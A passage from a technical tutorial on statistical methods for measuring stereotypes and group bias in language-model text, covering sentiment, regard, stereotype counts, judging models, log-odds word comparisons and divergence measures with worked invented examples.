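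VADER's ceiling also exaggerates the improvement. Inverting the formula converts scores of 0.40 and 0.60 to totals of about 1.7 and 2.9 rating points, and scores of 0.82 and 0.84 to about 5.5 and 6.0. The gap fell by roughly 60% in rating points but by 90% in scores. This conversion is rough because the formula applies to single texts, not averages, but it shows that part of the apparent progress could come from version 2 writing more warmly about everyone. Checking whether the change between versions is larger than chance needs a separate test. Version 2 could still stereotype X in flattering terms.

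### Comparing whole distributions

Two groups can have the same average score even though the model writes about them very differently. Suppose a scorer that runs from 0 to 1 gives these results for four invented texts about each group:

- **Group X:** 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5
- **Group Y:** 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8

Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero. But every text about X is neutral, while half of the texts about Y are negative and half are positive.

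The Wasserstein-1 distance detects this difference. When both groups have the same number of texts, the evaluator sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest, pairs them in order, and averages the absolute differences. Here every pair differs by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3.

Huang and colleagues explain the same quantity in terms of thresholds. Choose a threshold τ, count a text as positive if its score S is above τ, and compare the two groups' shares of positive texts. The distance is the average difference over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

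W₁ = average over τ of |P(S_X > τ) − P(S_Y > τ)|.

In the example, the shares differ by 0.5 for every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 and are equal elsewhere, which again gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold, and the scores don't need to follow a bell curve.

Huang and colleagues had language models continue sentences such as "My friend is a baker, and we", changing only the occupation, country or personal name. They sampled 1,000 continuations of each opening. GPT-2 wrote more positively after "baker" than after "accountant", and the distance between the two sentiment distributions was 0.13.

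They summarised these distances with two metrics. Their individual fairness metric compares the groups separately for each opening and then averages the distances. Their group fairness metric pools all the openings and compares each group's scores with those of the whole set. Pooling can hide differences that cancel out, as when a model is warmer about X in stories and warmer about Y in letters. However, the individual metric needs many texts per prompt. The developer in the invented example has only one text per prompt, group and version, so pooling is the only option.

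The distance doesn't show which group the model favours, so it is best reported with the gap between the averages. It is never smaller than the absolute value of that gap. Two samples from the same distribution will almost always be some distance apart by chance. To estimate how large that distance can be, the evaluator can randomly swap the labels X and Y within pairs, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. A real difference should exceed nearly all of the shuffled distances.

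A small distance is not always desirable, since a model could achieve it by ignoring the group in the prompt. When Huang and colleagues trained a model on news articles to reduce its sentiment differences between occupations, their strongest setting also cut the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation from 9.9% to 1.8%.

### Regard

Sentiment covers everything in a text, including people and events that have nothing to do with the group. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced regard to measure how favourably a text presents the group itself. They illustrate the difference with four sentences in which XYZ stands for a member of any group:

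| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | Positive | Negative |
| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." | Negative | Positive |
| "XYZ was very bright and was always helpful." | Positive | Positive |
| "XYZ was a major bully." | Negative | Negative |

A sentence's sentiment can differ from its regard for the person it describes. The sentence can sound positive because that person's friend is in a good mood, or negative because something sad happens to an admirable person. Regard also takes social standing into account, which sentiment scores may not reflect. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral because the sentence contains no emotional words.

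To find out how often the two measures disagree, Sheng and colleagues asked three people to label each of 360 generated sentences for sentiment and regard. Among the 302 sentences they kept, the correlation between the two labels was 0.95 for sentences about a person's reputation, but only 0.70 for sentences about jobs. VADER's scores correlated less well with the human labels for regard, at 0.69 and 0.54 respectively. Descriptions of a reputation tend to contain adjectives that reveal the author's opinion, whereas job titles are neutral words for occupations of very unequal status.

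Regard is therefore the better choice when the text is about a member of the group, as in a biography, persona or reference letter, and especially when it discusses work, crime or misfortune. Sentiment is better for measuring overall tone, or when the text isn't about the group at all. For example, an evaluator might use sentiment to compare how warmly a chatbot answers Black and White users who ask about their tax returns. Neither measure detects favourable stereotypes.

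Evaluators should check the original regard classifier carefully before using it on text from current models. Sheng and colleagues trained a BERT model on 212 short sentences and tested it on 30, where it was just under 80% accurate. The sentences covered women and men, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. A long persona describing a Middle Eastern nonbinary person is unlike anything in the training set. Evaluators can score such a text sentence by sentence or give a judging model the definition of regard, but in either case they should compare a sample of the results with human labels.

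Sheng and colleagues' classifier showed larger differences in negative portrayals in GPT-2's continuations than VADER did. Black and gay people received more negative regard than White and straight people in sentences about both reputation and jobs. Men fared worse than women in sentences about reputation but better in sentences about jobs, so averaging the two would have partly hidden the difference between men and women.

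### BOLD

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, applied sentiment, regard and several other measures to a much larger set of prompts. They took the openings of 23,679 sentences from English Wikipedia, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". The openings cover 43 groups defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. Three early language models, GPT-2, BERT and CTRL, continued the sentences, with CTRL writing in three different styles. Dhamala and colleagues compared the results with the original Wikipedia text on these measures:

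- **Sentiment**, scored with VADER.
- **Regard**, scored with the classifier from Sheng and colleagues. They used it only for men, women, African Americans and European Americans because its training data covered so few groups.
- **Toxicity**, scored with a classifier for insults, threats and other abuse.
- **Psycholinguistic norms**, which use ratings of words to estimate emotions such as joy, anger and fear.
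- **Gender polarity**, which measures whether the wording leans male or female. They used it for the prompts about professions.

They also asked crowd workers to label samples of the texts, with at least three people per text. The correlation with the human labels was between 0.88 and 0.92 for the versions of gender polarity, 0.58 for toxicity and 0.52 for sentiment. They did not validate regard. VADER agreed with people on 81% of texts, but it did best on neutral ones. Of the texts it labelled negative, people considered only 46% negative. This is much worse than its performance on tweets, and it matters because the comparison between races relied on the share of negative texts:

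| Share of texts | African American | European American | Hispanic and Latino | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| Toxic | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The share of text with negative regard was also slightly higher for African Americans than for European Americans in five of the six sources. Dhamala and colleagues conclude that all three measures show a consistent bias against African Americans.

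The direction is consistent, but the evidence for bias in the models is weaker than this suggests. The difference in negative sentiment between African Americans and European Americans is only 0.7 percentage points. The largest difference in negative regard, 1.3 points, occurred in the Wikipedia text, which people wrote. The prompts were also not paired. Each prompt in the race category came from an article about a real person, so differences could come from events in those people's lives as well as from the model.

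### Subtracting a reference text

Researchers still use BOLD's prompts and the regard classifier. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave 2,219 of the prompts to Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B and asked for one-sentence responses. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, White or Singaporean. Others implied the user's identity by using African American Vernacular English, standard American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

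A prompt about a politician's conviction will lead to negative text no matter who asks. To account for this, Haq and Saldías subtracted the classifier's probability of negative regard for the original Wikipedia text from its probability for the response. A result above zero means the response was more negative than the original.

When users stated their identity, this measure was 0.005 lower for Black users and 0.008 lower for Singaporean users than for White users. When dialect signalled their identity, it was 0.006 higher for Black users and 0.016 higher for Singaporean users. Haq and Saldías interpret this as a sign that safety training responds to explicit labels and that dialect bypasses it. However, the differences are very small on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier measured regard for the subject of the prompt, not for the user.

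Subtracting a reference helps most when the groups have different prompts. With paired prompts and one shared reference, it has no effect on the gap, because

(R_X − R_ref) − (R_Y − R_ref) = R_X − R_Y,

where R is the negative-regard score of each text. The reference can also be biased. Dhamala and colleagues warn against treating Wikipedia as a fair baseline. If its articles present one group less favourably, subtracting their scores would make a model that copies this pattern look unbiased.

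### Testing and correcting the scorer

To check whether a gap comes from the scorer instead of the model, the evaluator scores sentences that are identical except for the group term, such as "Alonzo feels angry" and "Adam feels angry". The sentences have the same tone, so any systematic difference between their scores is bias in the scorer.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* compared four scorers by applying this test to the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 sentences. The sentiment classifier scored sentences about women roughly 0.04 higher than those about men, and sentences with European American names roughly 0.03 higher than those with African American names. For regard, both differences were about 0.02. Gender polarity scores differed more, but this measure is meant to detect gendered words, so some difference between "he" and "she" is expected.

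In the invented example, a scorer bias of 0.03 would matter little for version 1, where the gap is 0.20. But it would be larger than version 2's gap of 0.02, and could have created that gap or hidden a bigger one.

The result for one set of groups doesn't apply to others. In a different dataset of near-identical sentence pairs, the same survey found that VADER scored sentences about poorer people 0.43 lower on average, largely because "poor" counts as a negative word in its word list. Sentences about disabled people scored 0.26 lower. The toxicity scorer had given similar scores to male and female terms, but it scored sentences with words such as "overweight" much higher. The evaluator therefore needs to run the test with the group terms used in the study.

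A scorer can also pass the test because it is insensitive. One that gave every sentence the same score would show no bias. The survey found that regard scores differed by less than 0.02 between majority and minority groups in a collection of often hateful Reddit comments, even though sentiment and toxicity differed clearly. It acknowledges that the regard classifier may be missing harmful content. The test set should therefore include sentences that ought to score differently, such as one about a kind person and one about a bully.

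The simplest correction is to hide the group before scoring. Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ". Other clues, such as a mention of a headscarf or an abuela, still reveal the group.

The evaluator can also score every generated text twice, once with its own group term and once with the other group's, and use the average. If the term raises or lowers all scores by the same amount, its effect cancels out of the gap between groups. This is more reliable than measuring the bias on short template sentences and subtracting it, because the same word can have a different effect in a long text, particularly near VADER's maximum score. The evaluator also has to swap names and pronouns, and leave out texts that no longer make sense after the swap.

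Neither correction helps if the scorer rates the texts incorrectly. To check for this, people need to label a random sample of texts from each group without seeing the automatic scores. If the scorer's ratings are too negative more often for one group than for the other, the evaluator should correct for the difference or use another scorer.

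## Counting stereotypes

A text with a flattering stereotype can still score high on both sentiment and regard, so the evaluator has to look for stereotypes directly. This requires a list of documented associations and a way to find them in the texts.

### Where the list comes from

Many stereotype lists come from surveys in social psychology. Researchers ask people which traits their society attributes to a group, and keep the most common answers. Marked Personas used lists that Ghavami and Peplau made this way. A survey shows that a stereotype exists outside the model, but it covers only the time and place in which it was done.

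Members of a group can add associations that outsiders miss. WinoQueer, a benchmark of anti-LGBTQ+ bias that Le Jeune and colleagues cite, involved the community in this way. Local people can also check candidate stereotypes that researchers have collected. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, gathered Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German that mentioned a group together with a trait. Three native speakers judged each post, and those judging English or Spanish posts had to live in the country the post was linked to. All three found the same kind of stereotype in 17,258 of 26,020 posts.

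An evaluator can also discover associations in a model's own output, without deciding in advance what to look for.

### Discovering associations: StereoTales

Le Jeune and colleagues did this on a large scale for StereoTales. All but one of the authors work at Giskard, a company that sells tests for AI systems. A finding that every model has a problem suits such a company, but the team released its code, stories and ratings, so others can check the work. It had four steps:

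1. **Writing.** The researchers listed 79 attribute values, such as "Muslim", "retired" and "illiterate", under 19 attributes. They combined each value with 36 scenarios, such as playing chess or going to jail, and native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. Each of 23 models wrote one story of about 200 words per combination, or 2,844 stories per language. The total was just over 650,000.
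2. **Extraction.** Three small language models read each story and recorded the main character's value for every attribute, or "unknown" if the story gave no clear evidence. The majority decided. In a manual check of 30 stories, the result contradicted the human label 4.8% of the time. It was "unknown" another 8.7% of the time, although a person had found a value.
3. **Testing.** For each model, Fisher's exact test showed whether one attribute depended on another, and then which pairs of values were responsible. This test calculates how likely such a pattern would be if the attributes were unrelated. The researchers corrected for the large number of tests, since some pairs would otherwise pass by chance.
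4. **Rating.** The first three steps produced 1,580 different associations. Each of 247 people in the UK rated 50 of them on a five-point scale for whether they reinforce a harmful stereotype, so each association received about eight ratings. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

To pass the third step, a pair also needed a lift of at least 2:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b).

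Here a is the value in the prompt and b is a value the model invented. If 10% of all characters work in finance but 30% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3.

Lift is the same in both directions when it is calculated from a single set of stories. Here it can differ, because the prompts fixed one attribute at a time and the two directions come from different stories. In the study's full table, characters working in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish in 12 models, and Jewish characters disproportionately worked in those fields in 9. The main text, however, gives 12 for the second direction.

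Models from different companies shared many harmful associations. All 23 models linked nonbinary characters with the arts and low income with basic education. A fifth or a quarter of the harmful associations (the paper gives both figures) appeared in at least half of the models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that users rated more highly on a public leaderboard produced slightly more harmful associations, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models.

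The harmful associations that a model produced depended heavily on the language of the prompt. About half of them appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. The link between living in the countryside and being illiterate appeared almost exclusively in languages that the researchers tie to developing countries. A list of harmful associations built from English stories would therefore miss many of those that the same model produces in Hindi or Arabic.

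Adding a prompt instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of associations found in at least two models from 393 to 327. Asking models to focus on "fairness and objectivity" had no detectable effect. Harmful associations fell from 94 to 81 under the first instruction, but this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The count of 20 to 45 harmful associations per model depends heavily on the raters' judgments. They rated the link between poor health and disability, which all 23 models produced, as harmful, and a link between being a child and being homeless as among the most benign. About 90% of the raters were White, and all lived in the UK, so they may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

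The prompts probably increased the number of associations too. They asked for a story that "reveals many details about the character's socio-economic background" and listed attributes to include, such as religion and immigration status. Few users ask for stories like that.

The number of associations also doesn't show how often stereotypes appear, because a lift of 2 could mean that a trait rose from 1% of stories to 2%, or from 30% to 60%. To measure frequency, an evaluator can list the harmful associations and count how often they appear in new texts. Counting them in the original stories would exaggerate the frequency, because they were listed for being unusually common there.

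### Word lists and false hits

The simplest way to count stereotypes is to search the texts for listed words. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes a Python package whose HONEST metric does this with a list of hurtful words. The model completes each prompt several times, and the score is the number of matches divided by the number of completions.

Word lists are cheap and anyone can check them, but they ignore context, which is what went wrong with the count of Black stereotypes in the Marked Personas study. They also produce false hits when a text rejects or discusses a stereotype. These invented sentences would all count:

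- **Negation:** "Maria was never lazy."
- **Quotation:** "'Girls are bad at maths,' her uncle used to say."
- **Criticism:** "His essay attacked the myth that immigrants are criminals."

A rule that looks for "not" or "never" just before the word can handle simple negation. Quotation and criticism are harder to detect because the evidence may be several sentences away. Sun removed quotations, ambiguous posts and counter-speech (replies that challenge a stereotype) when building the Reddit dataset.

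It is better to label texts that deny a stereotype separately than to delete them, because deleting them would change the sample and they can still be informative. If a model repeatedly describes Latina characters as not lazy but never describes White characters this way, it is treating the groups differently.

Using a comparison group won't remove false hits from texts that criticise a stereotype, because those texts are mostly about the stereotyped group. If a developer trains a model to challenge stereotypes, the number of hits could even rise, making the improvement look like an increase in bias. People should therefore read a random sample of the hits for each group, and a sample of the texts without hits to see what the word list missed.

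### Co-occurrence and HELM's formula

Another method counts how often words for a group appear in the same text as a target word, such as an occupation. It suits texts whose prompts don't specify a group. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, is a large benchmark from Stanford that includes a measure called stereotypical associations. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues implement it with this formula:

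ST(w)ₐ = Σ_{aᵢ ∈ A} Σ_Y C(aᵢ, Y) · 1[C(w, Y) > 0].

Here w is the target word, A is the list of words for group a, and C(aᵢ, Y) is the number of times the word aᵢ appears in text Y. The last factor is 1 if the target word appears in the text and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts every occurrence of the group's words in texts that contain the target word.

The evaluator then divides each group's count by the total for all groups and compares these shares with a reference, normally an equal share for each group. The distance between the shares and the reference is half the sum of the absolute differences. The full version, in Bouchard's *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness* (2024), averages this distance over all the target words.

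HELM illustrates the measure with four short texts, three of which mention a mathematician. Those three contain three male words ("his", "he" and "his") and one female word ("her"), so the shares are 3/4 and 1/4. The distance from an even split is

½ × (|3/4 − 1/2| + |1/4 − 1/2|) = 0.25.

The fourth text is about a father, son and daughter playing soccer. Across all four texts, 5 of the 7 gendered words are male, about 71%. The 75% for mathematicians is barely higher, so most of the measured distance comes from the model mentioning men more often in general. Using the overall shares as the reference would reduce the distance from 0.25 to about 0.04. HELM allows other references, and the overall shares are better for testing whether the word "mathematician" has a particular association with men.

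The count also depends on the word lists and on how often a text repeats a pronoun. In one FairLangProc example with the target word "baking", the sentence "My aunt is baking, do you want to try?" adds nothing to the female count because "aunt" isn't on the list. A text that used "she" ten times would add ten. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* warns that such counts can be brittle, partly because writers explicitly mark some groups more often than others, as with "male nurse" and "female nurse".

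An older measure, the co-occurrence bias score, counts only group words near the target word, for example within ten words on either side. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, so the sign shows which group is more associated with the word. But it averages over the target words, so a word more associated with men can cancel one more associated with women.

Opposite biases can't cancel out in HELM's distance, but it doesn't show the direction of a bias. If three of the four gendered words near "mathematician" had been female, the distance would still have been 0.25.

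Sun raises the same issue about a multiple-choice test. For each post, six models each chose ten times between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical completion. If X is the number of stereotypical choices, the score is 2|X − 5| / 10. A model that always chose the stereotype and one that always chose the counter-stereotype would both score 1. Sun therefore interprets the score as measuring how concentrated the choices are, not whether the model endorses the stereotype.

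Even a model that chose at random would average about 0.25 on this test, because ten coin flips usually don't split evenly. A reader who took 0 as the score of an unbiased model would see bias where there was none. Reporting the share of stereotypical choices alongside the score would solve both problems.

### Classifiers and judging models

A stereotype classifier works like a sentiment classifier but estimates the probability that a text contains a stereotype. A judging model is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to do the same. It can take the whole text into account, so it is more likely to distinguish a stereotype from criticism of one.

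In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an early large-scale example from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) investigated whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names, which it can store between conversations. They took real users' opening messages and generated new answers as if the user had a name typical of one group or another. GPT-4o then judged pairs of answers. The study measured how the chatbot treated its users, but the same method can be applied to how a chatbot describes groups.

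At first, the researchers told the judge which group had received which answer. It labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. They fixed this by hiding the groups and asking the judge whether it would be a harmful stereotype to give answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man, to do the reverse, or neither. The judge assessed every pair in both orders.

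Random variation can also look like a stereotype. One user asked for projects for "ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. Then a quarter of the pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore used a net rate:

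net rate = share of stereotypical pairs − share of reversed pairs.

In this example it is 25% − 25% = 0.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats. It was highest when users asked for a story, and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged more than 2% on those requests. The other five models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, stayed below 1% on all 66 task types.

To check the judge, the researchers asked people to rate some of the same pairs. They used 50 pairs for gender and a similar design for race:

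| Groups compared | Correlation between the judge and people | Pairs where both leaned the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The judge was a good substitute for people on gender, but a poor one for Hispanic and White names. The second column of figures is less informative because many pairs had ratings close to zero, where the direction hardly matters. Other judges didn't agree with people much better overall, although Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. These models are old, and newer judges may do better.

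StereoTales provides more recent evidence that a judge's reliability depends on the group. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models to rate the same associations as the human panel, the average ratings correlated at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. An evaluator who validated a judge only on gender could therefore be misled about how well it detects religious stereotypes.

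### Choosing the denominator

The same hits can produce very different rates. Suppose two models, A and B, each receive 100 prompts about one group, and every full answer is 100 words long. Model A answers all of them, and 20 answers contain three listed words each. Model B refuses 40 prompts, and 15 of its 60 answers contain one listed word each.

| Denominator | Model A | Model B | Higher rate |
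|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the answers | 60 / 10,000 = 0.6% | 15 / 6,000 = 0.25% | A |
| All texts, including refusals | 20 / 100 = 20% | 15 / 100 = 15% | A |
| Answered prompts | 20 / 100 = 20% | 15 / 60 = 25% | B |

The rate per word is higher for A because A repeats itself. The rate per text treats B's refusals as texts without stereotypes, which makes B look better. Only the rate per answered prompt shows how likely a reader is to find a stereotype in an answer. This rate is usually the best one to report, together with the refusal rate. A model could still lower its rate per answered prompt by refusing the prompts most likely to produce stereotypes.

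Some measures use other denominators. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes one that divides the number of times a religious group appears with words about violence by the group's total mentions. A model could lower this rate by naming the group more often in the same violent stories.

Bouchard defines two ways to summarize a stereotype classifier's results when a model answers each prompt several times. The stereotype fraction is the share of all answers that the classifier flags. The stereotype probability is the share of prompts with at least one flagged answer, and Bouchard suggests 25 answers per prompt. If every answer has an independent 4% chance of being flagged, the expected fraction is 4%, but the expected probability is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%. Both figures are correct, but reporting "64% stereotyped" without saying that it is a share of prompts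 would mislead almost all readers.

The measured rate also depends on the range of prompts. OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1% covers all kinds of chats, including requests to debug code, where a gender stereotype is unlikely to appear.

### Comparing the rate with another group's

The rate of stereotype words in texts about one group is hard to interpret alone, because lists of stereotypes contain ordinary words, such as "strong" and "tall", that a model might use about anyone. Counting the same words in texts about another group gives a baseline for comparison.

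In the invented example running through these sections, the developer calculates the share of texts that contain at least one stereotype from a list of stereotypes of X. With no refusals, the rate per text equals the rate per answered prompt.

| Invented example | Texts about X | Texts about Y | Difference, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 ± 4.8 points |
| Version 2 | 34% | 10% | 24 ± 4.9 points |

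The margin for version 1 is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/500 + 0.1 × 0.9/500) = 0.048. Like the margins for sentiment, it does not account for the pairing of the prompts. Both versions clearly use these associations more often for X than for Y. The 4-point increase between versions is smaller than the margin of either difference and could easily be due to chance.

The developer should report the two rates as well as the difference. If version 2 had used the same stereotypes in 34% of the texts about Y, the difference would have been zero even though the texts about X were no better. The choice of Y also affects the result. If two immigrant groups both appear as hard-working and poor, comparing them with each other would hide a stereotype that a comparison with an unmarked group would reveal.

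## Comparing the words used to describe each group

A stereotype count can find only the associations on its list. To find others, an evaluator can compare how often each word appears in texts about X and texts about Y. This requires only word counts, but the obvious ways of ranking the words don't work.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, demonstrated the problem by looking for the words that set Democrats and Republicans apart in US senators' speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate from the other's, the top words included "to" and "the", because very common words differ a lot in absolute terms by chance alone. When they divided the parties' odds instead, rare words rose to the top. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which makes sense, but the odds of using "April" were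 7.4 times as high. Deleting common words in advance doesn't fix this, because a standard list of words to delete would include "her", which matters a great deal in a debate about abortion.

Both rankings ignore how uncertain each difference is. The method that Monroe and colleagues recommend takes this into account.

### The log-odds ratio with a prior

In the invented example, "resilient" appears 90 times in version 2's texts about X and 15 times in its texts about Y. Each group's texts contain 50,000 words. The calculation has five steps:

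1. Count the word and all words in each group's texts. Call the word's counts y_X and y_Y, and the totals n_X and n_Y.
2. Add a prior, which is a small amount of imaginary text, to both groups. Here it contains 1,000 words (α₀), of which one is "resilient" (α_w). The adjusted counts are 91 and 16, each out of 51,000.
3. Calculate each group's odds, which are the adjusted count of the word divided by the adjusted count of all other words. Take the natural logarithm of each and subtract:

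   δ = ln[(y_X + α_w) / (n_X + α₀ − y_X − α_w)] − ln[(y_Y + α_w) / (n_Y + α₀ − y_Y − α_w)]

   = ln(91 / 50,909) − ln(16 / 50,984) ≈ 1.74.

4. Estimate the variance of this difference as 1/(y_X + α_w) + 1/(y_Y + α_w). Here it is 1/91 + 1/16 ≈ 0.073, so the standard error is √0.073 ≈ 0.27.
5. Divide the difference by its standard error to get the z-score, 1.74 / 0.27 ≈ 6.4.

A log-odds difference of 1.74 means that the odds of "resilient" are about 5.7 times (e^1.74) as high in texts about X. Without the prior, the ratio would be 6. The prior pulls both groups towards the same rate, so it takes more evidence to show a difference. It also prevents a word that never appears in one group's texts from producing an infinite ratio.

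This is called a Dirichlet prior, after the probability distribution behind it. The prior works best when it reflects how common each word is in general. Monroe and colleagues based theirs on Senate speeches about many topics. Compared with z-scores that used almost no prior information, this prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the top 20 Republican words and brought in forms of "alive", "infant" and "brutal". Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset as the prior. The invented prior of one use per 1,000 words is close to the combined rate for X and Y, 105 uses in 100,000 words.

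The next table adds two more invented words, with priors set in proportion to their overall use.

| Invented example | Uses for X | Uses for Y | Log-odds difference | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3,000 | 2,900 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| "resilient" | 90 | 15 | 1.74 | 0.27 | 6.4 |
| "lighthouse" | 3 | 0 | 4.62 | 5.80 | 0.8 |

"The" has the largest difference in uses and "lighthouse" the largest difference in log-odds, but only "resilient" has a high z-score.

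The variance formula assumes that each word is drawn independently, but words in real text are not independent. If each text that contained "resilient" used it three times, the 90 uses would come from 30 texts. The standard error would then be about √3 times as large, and the z-score would fall to about 3.7. The evaluator can account for this repetition by resampling whole prompts with the bootstrap, or by counting the texts that contain the word instead of counting every use.

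### Testing thousands of words

For a single word, a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. If the texts contain 5,000 different words, as many as 250 could pass that threshold without really differing between the groups.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of words. With 5,000 words, a word needs a p-value below 0.00001, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.4. "Resilient" passes easily. The correction makes even one false positive unlikely, but it discards many real differences.

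The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the words it keeps. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with

(k / m) × q,

where m is the number of words and q is the acceptable share of false positives. For 5,000 words and a share of 5%, the 100th smallest p-value has to be at most 0.001. The procedure keeps every word up to the last one that meets its limit. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, applied it to comparisons between models.

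Running the method on texts that shouldn't differ is also a useful check. Monroe and colleagues did this with speeches congratulating sports teams from senators' home states, using a variant of the method whose prior sets unclear differences to exactly zero. They found only a handful of very slightly partisan words, such as "football" for Republicans.

### Groups defined by two traits

For groups such as Black women, Cheng and colleagues kept only the words that passed the 1.96 threshold against both White personas and men's personas. Passing both tests doesn't show that a word is specific to Black women. "Beautiful" passed both, but it also distinguished Black personas in general and women in general. "Her" passed because the White personas included men and nonbinary people. An evaluator studying what the model writes about Black women in particular should also compare them with White women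 and with Black men. A word that stands out in both comparisons is harder to explain by race or gender alone.

### Measuring the whole difference

A list of words doesn't show how different the two groups' texts are overall. Jensen–Shannon divergence summarises the difference in one number. Let P and Q be the word frequencies in the two groups' texts, and let M be their average. Then

JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

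where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next word is: H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common, as *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) explains.

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes the divergence as the average amount of information, in bits, that one random word provides about which of two sources it came from. For example, if one text is 75% "strong" and 25% "kind", and another has the reverse proportions, the divergence is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

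The total is also the sum of each word's contribution. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses these contributions to list the words that add most to the difference between marked and unmarked groups, after removing references to gender, race and ethnicity. In the invented example, "resilient" contributes only about 0.0004 bits.

Small samples inflate the divergence. Even if a model wrote about X and Y in the same way, some words would by chance appear more often in one group's texts, and every such difference adds to the total. More text reduces the inflation, but slowly, because so many words are rare. In typical texts, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to r^(−γ), where r is its rank from most to least common. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) shows that the inflation then shrinks in proportion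 to N^(−1+1/γ), where N is the number of words in each sample. If γ is 1.5, halving the inflation takes eight times as much text. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) extended this analysis to texts of unequal length. In its tests on books, the divergence was robust to differences in length, but a measure that compared only which words appeared was not.

The inflation can hide a trend. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) studied how differently Democrats and Republicans had spoken in Congress since 1873. The data contained 508,352 different two-word phrases, many of them rare. Without a correction for the inflation, speech seemed no more partisan in recent years than in the past. The corrected estimates show that the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech rose from 57%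 in 1989–1990 to 73% in 2007–2009.

To check for remaining bias, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned parties to speakers at random and repeated the calculation. An evaluator can get a baseline for the divergence in the same way, by shuffling the labels within pairs of texts, as for the Wasserstein distance. Subtracting the average shuffled divergence from the real one gives the divergence above baseline. Each version of the model needs its own baseline because a wider vocabulary inflates the divergence more.

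In the invented example, the divergence above baseline rises from 0.03 in version 1 to 0.06 in version 2, so the wording differs more between the groups even though the gap in sentiment almost disappeared. "Resilient" contributes only about 1/140 of the 0.06, so the developer needs to read the whole list of distinguishing words to find out what changed.

### Guessing the group

A classifier that predicts which group a text describes, like the one in the Marked Personas study, also measures the overall difference in wording. The evaluator trains it on some of the texts, with names, pronouns and group labels removed, and tests it on the rest. With two groups of equal size, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so accuracy clearly above that means the remaining words differ between the groups.

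All the texts from one prompt should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier could learn details of a prompt and appear more accurate than it would be on new prompts. A shuffled baseline is also useful. Gentzkow and colleagues report that a measure based on classifier accuracy, used in Peterson and Spirling's study of the UK House of Commons, indicated party differences even in fictitious data where speech didn't depend on party.

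Classifier accuracy is easy to understand but tracks change poorly, because small differences in wording add up over a long text and push accuracy close to 100%. In the invented example, each text has 100 words. If the words were independent, an ideal classifier would be right about 98% of the time for version 1 and more than 99% for version 2, a small rise even though the divergence doubled. Testing the classifier on single sentences would make a change easier to see.

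Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to choose the distinguishing words. A senator's party influences the words they use, but a classifier reverses this and predicts the party from the words, even though the researcher already knows the party. The same applies to generated text, where the evaluator chose the group in the prompt. This is a good reason to prefer log-odds for listing the words, but the objection matters less when measuring how well the text predicts the group.

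### Cramér's V for occupations and other categories

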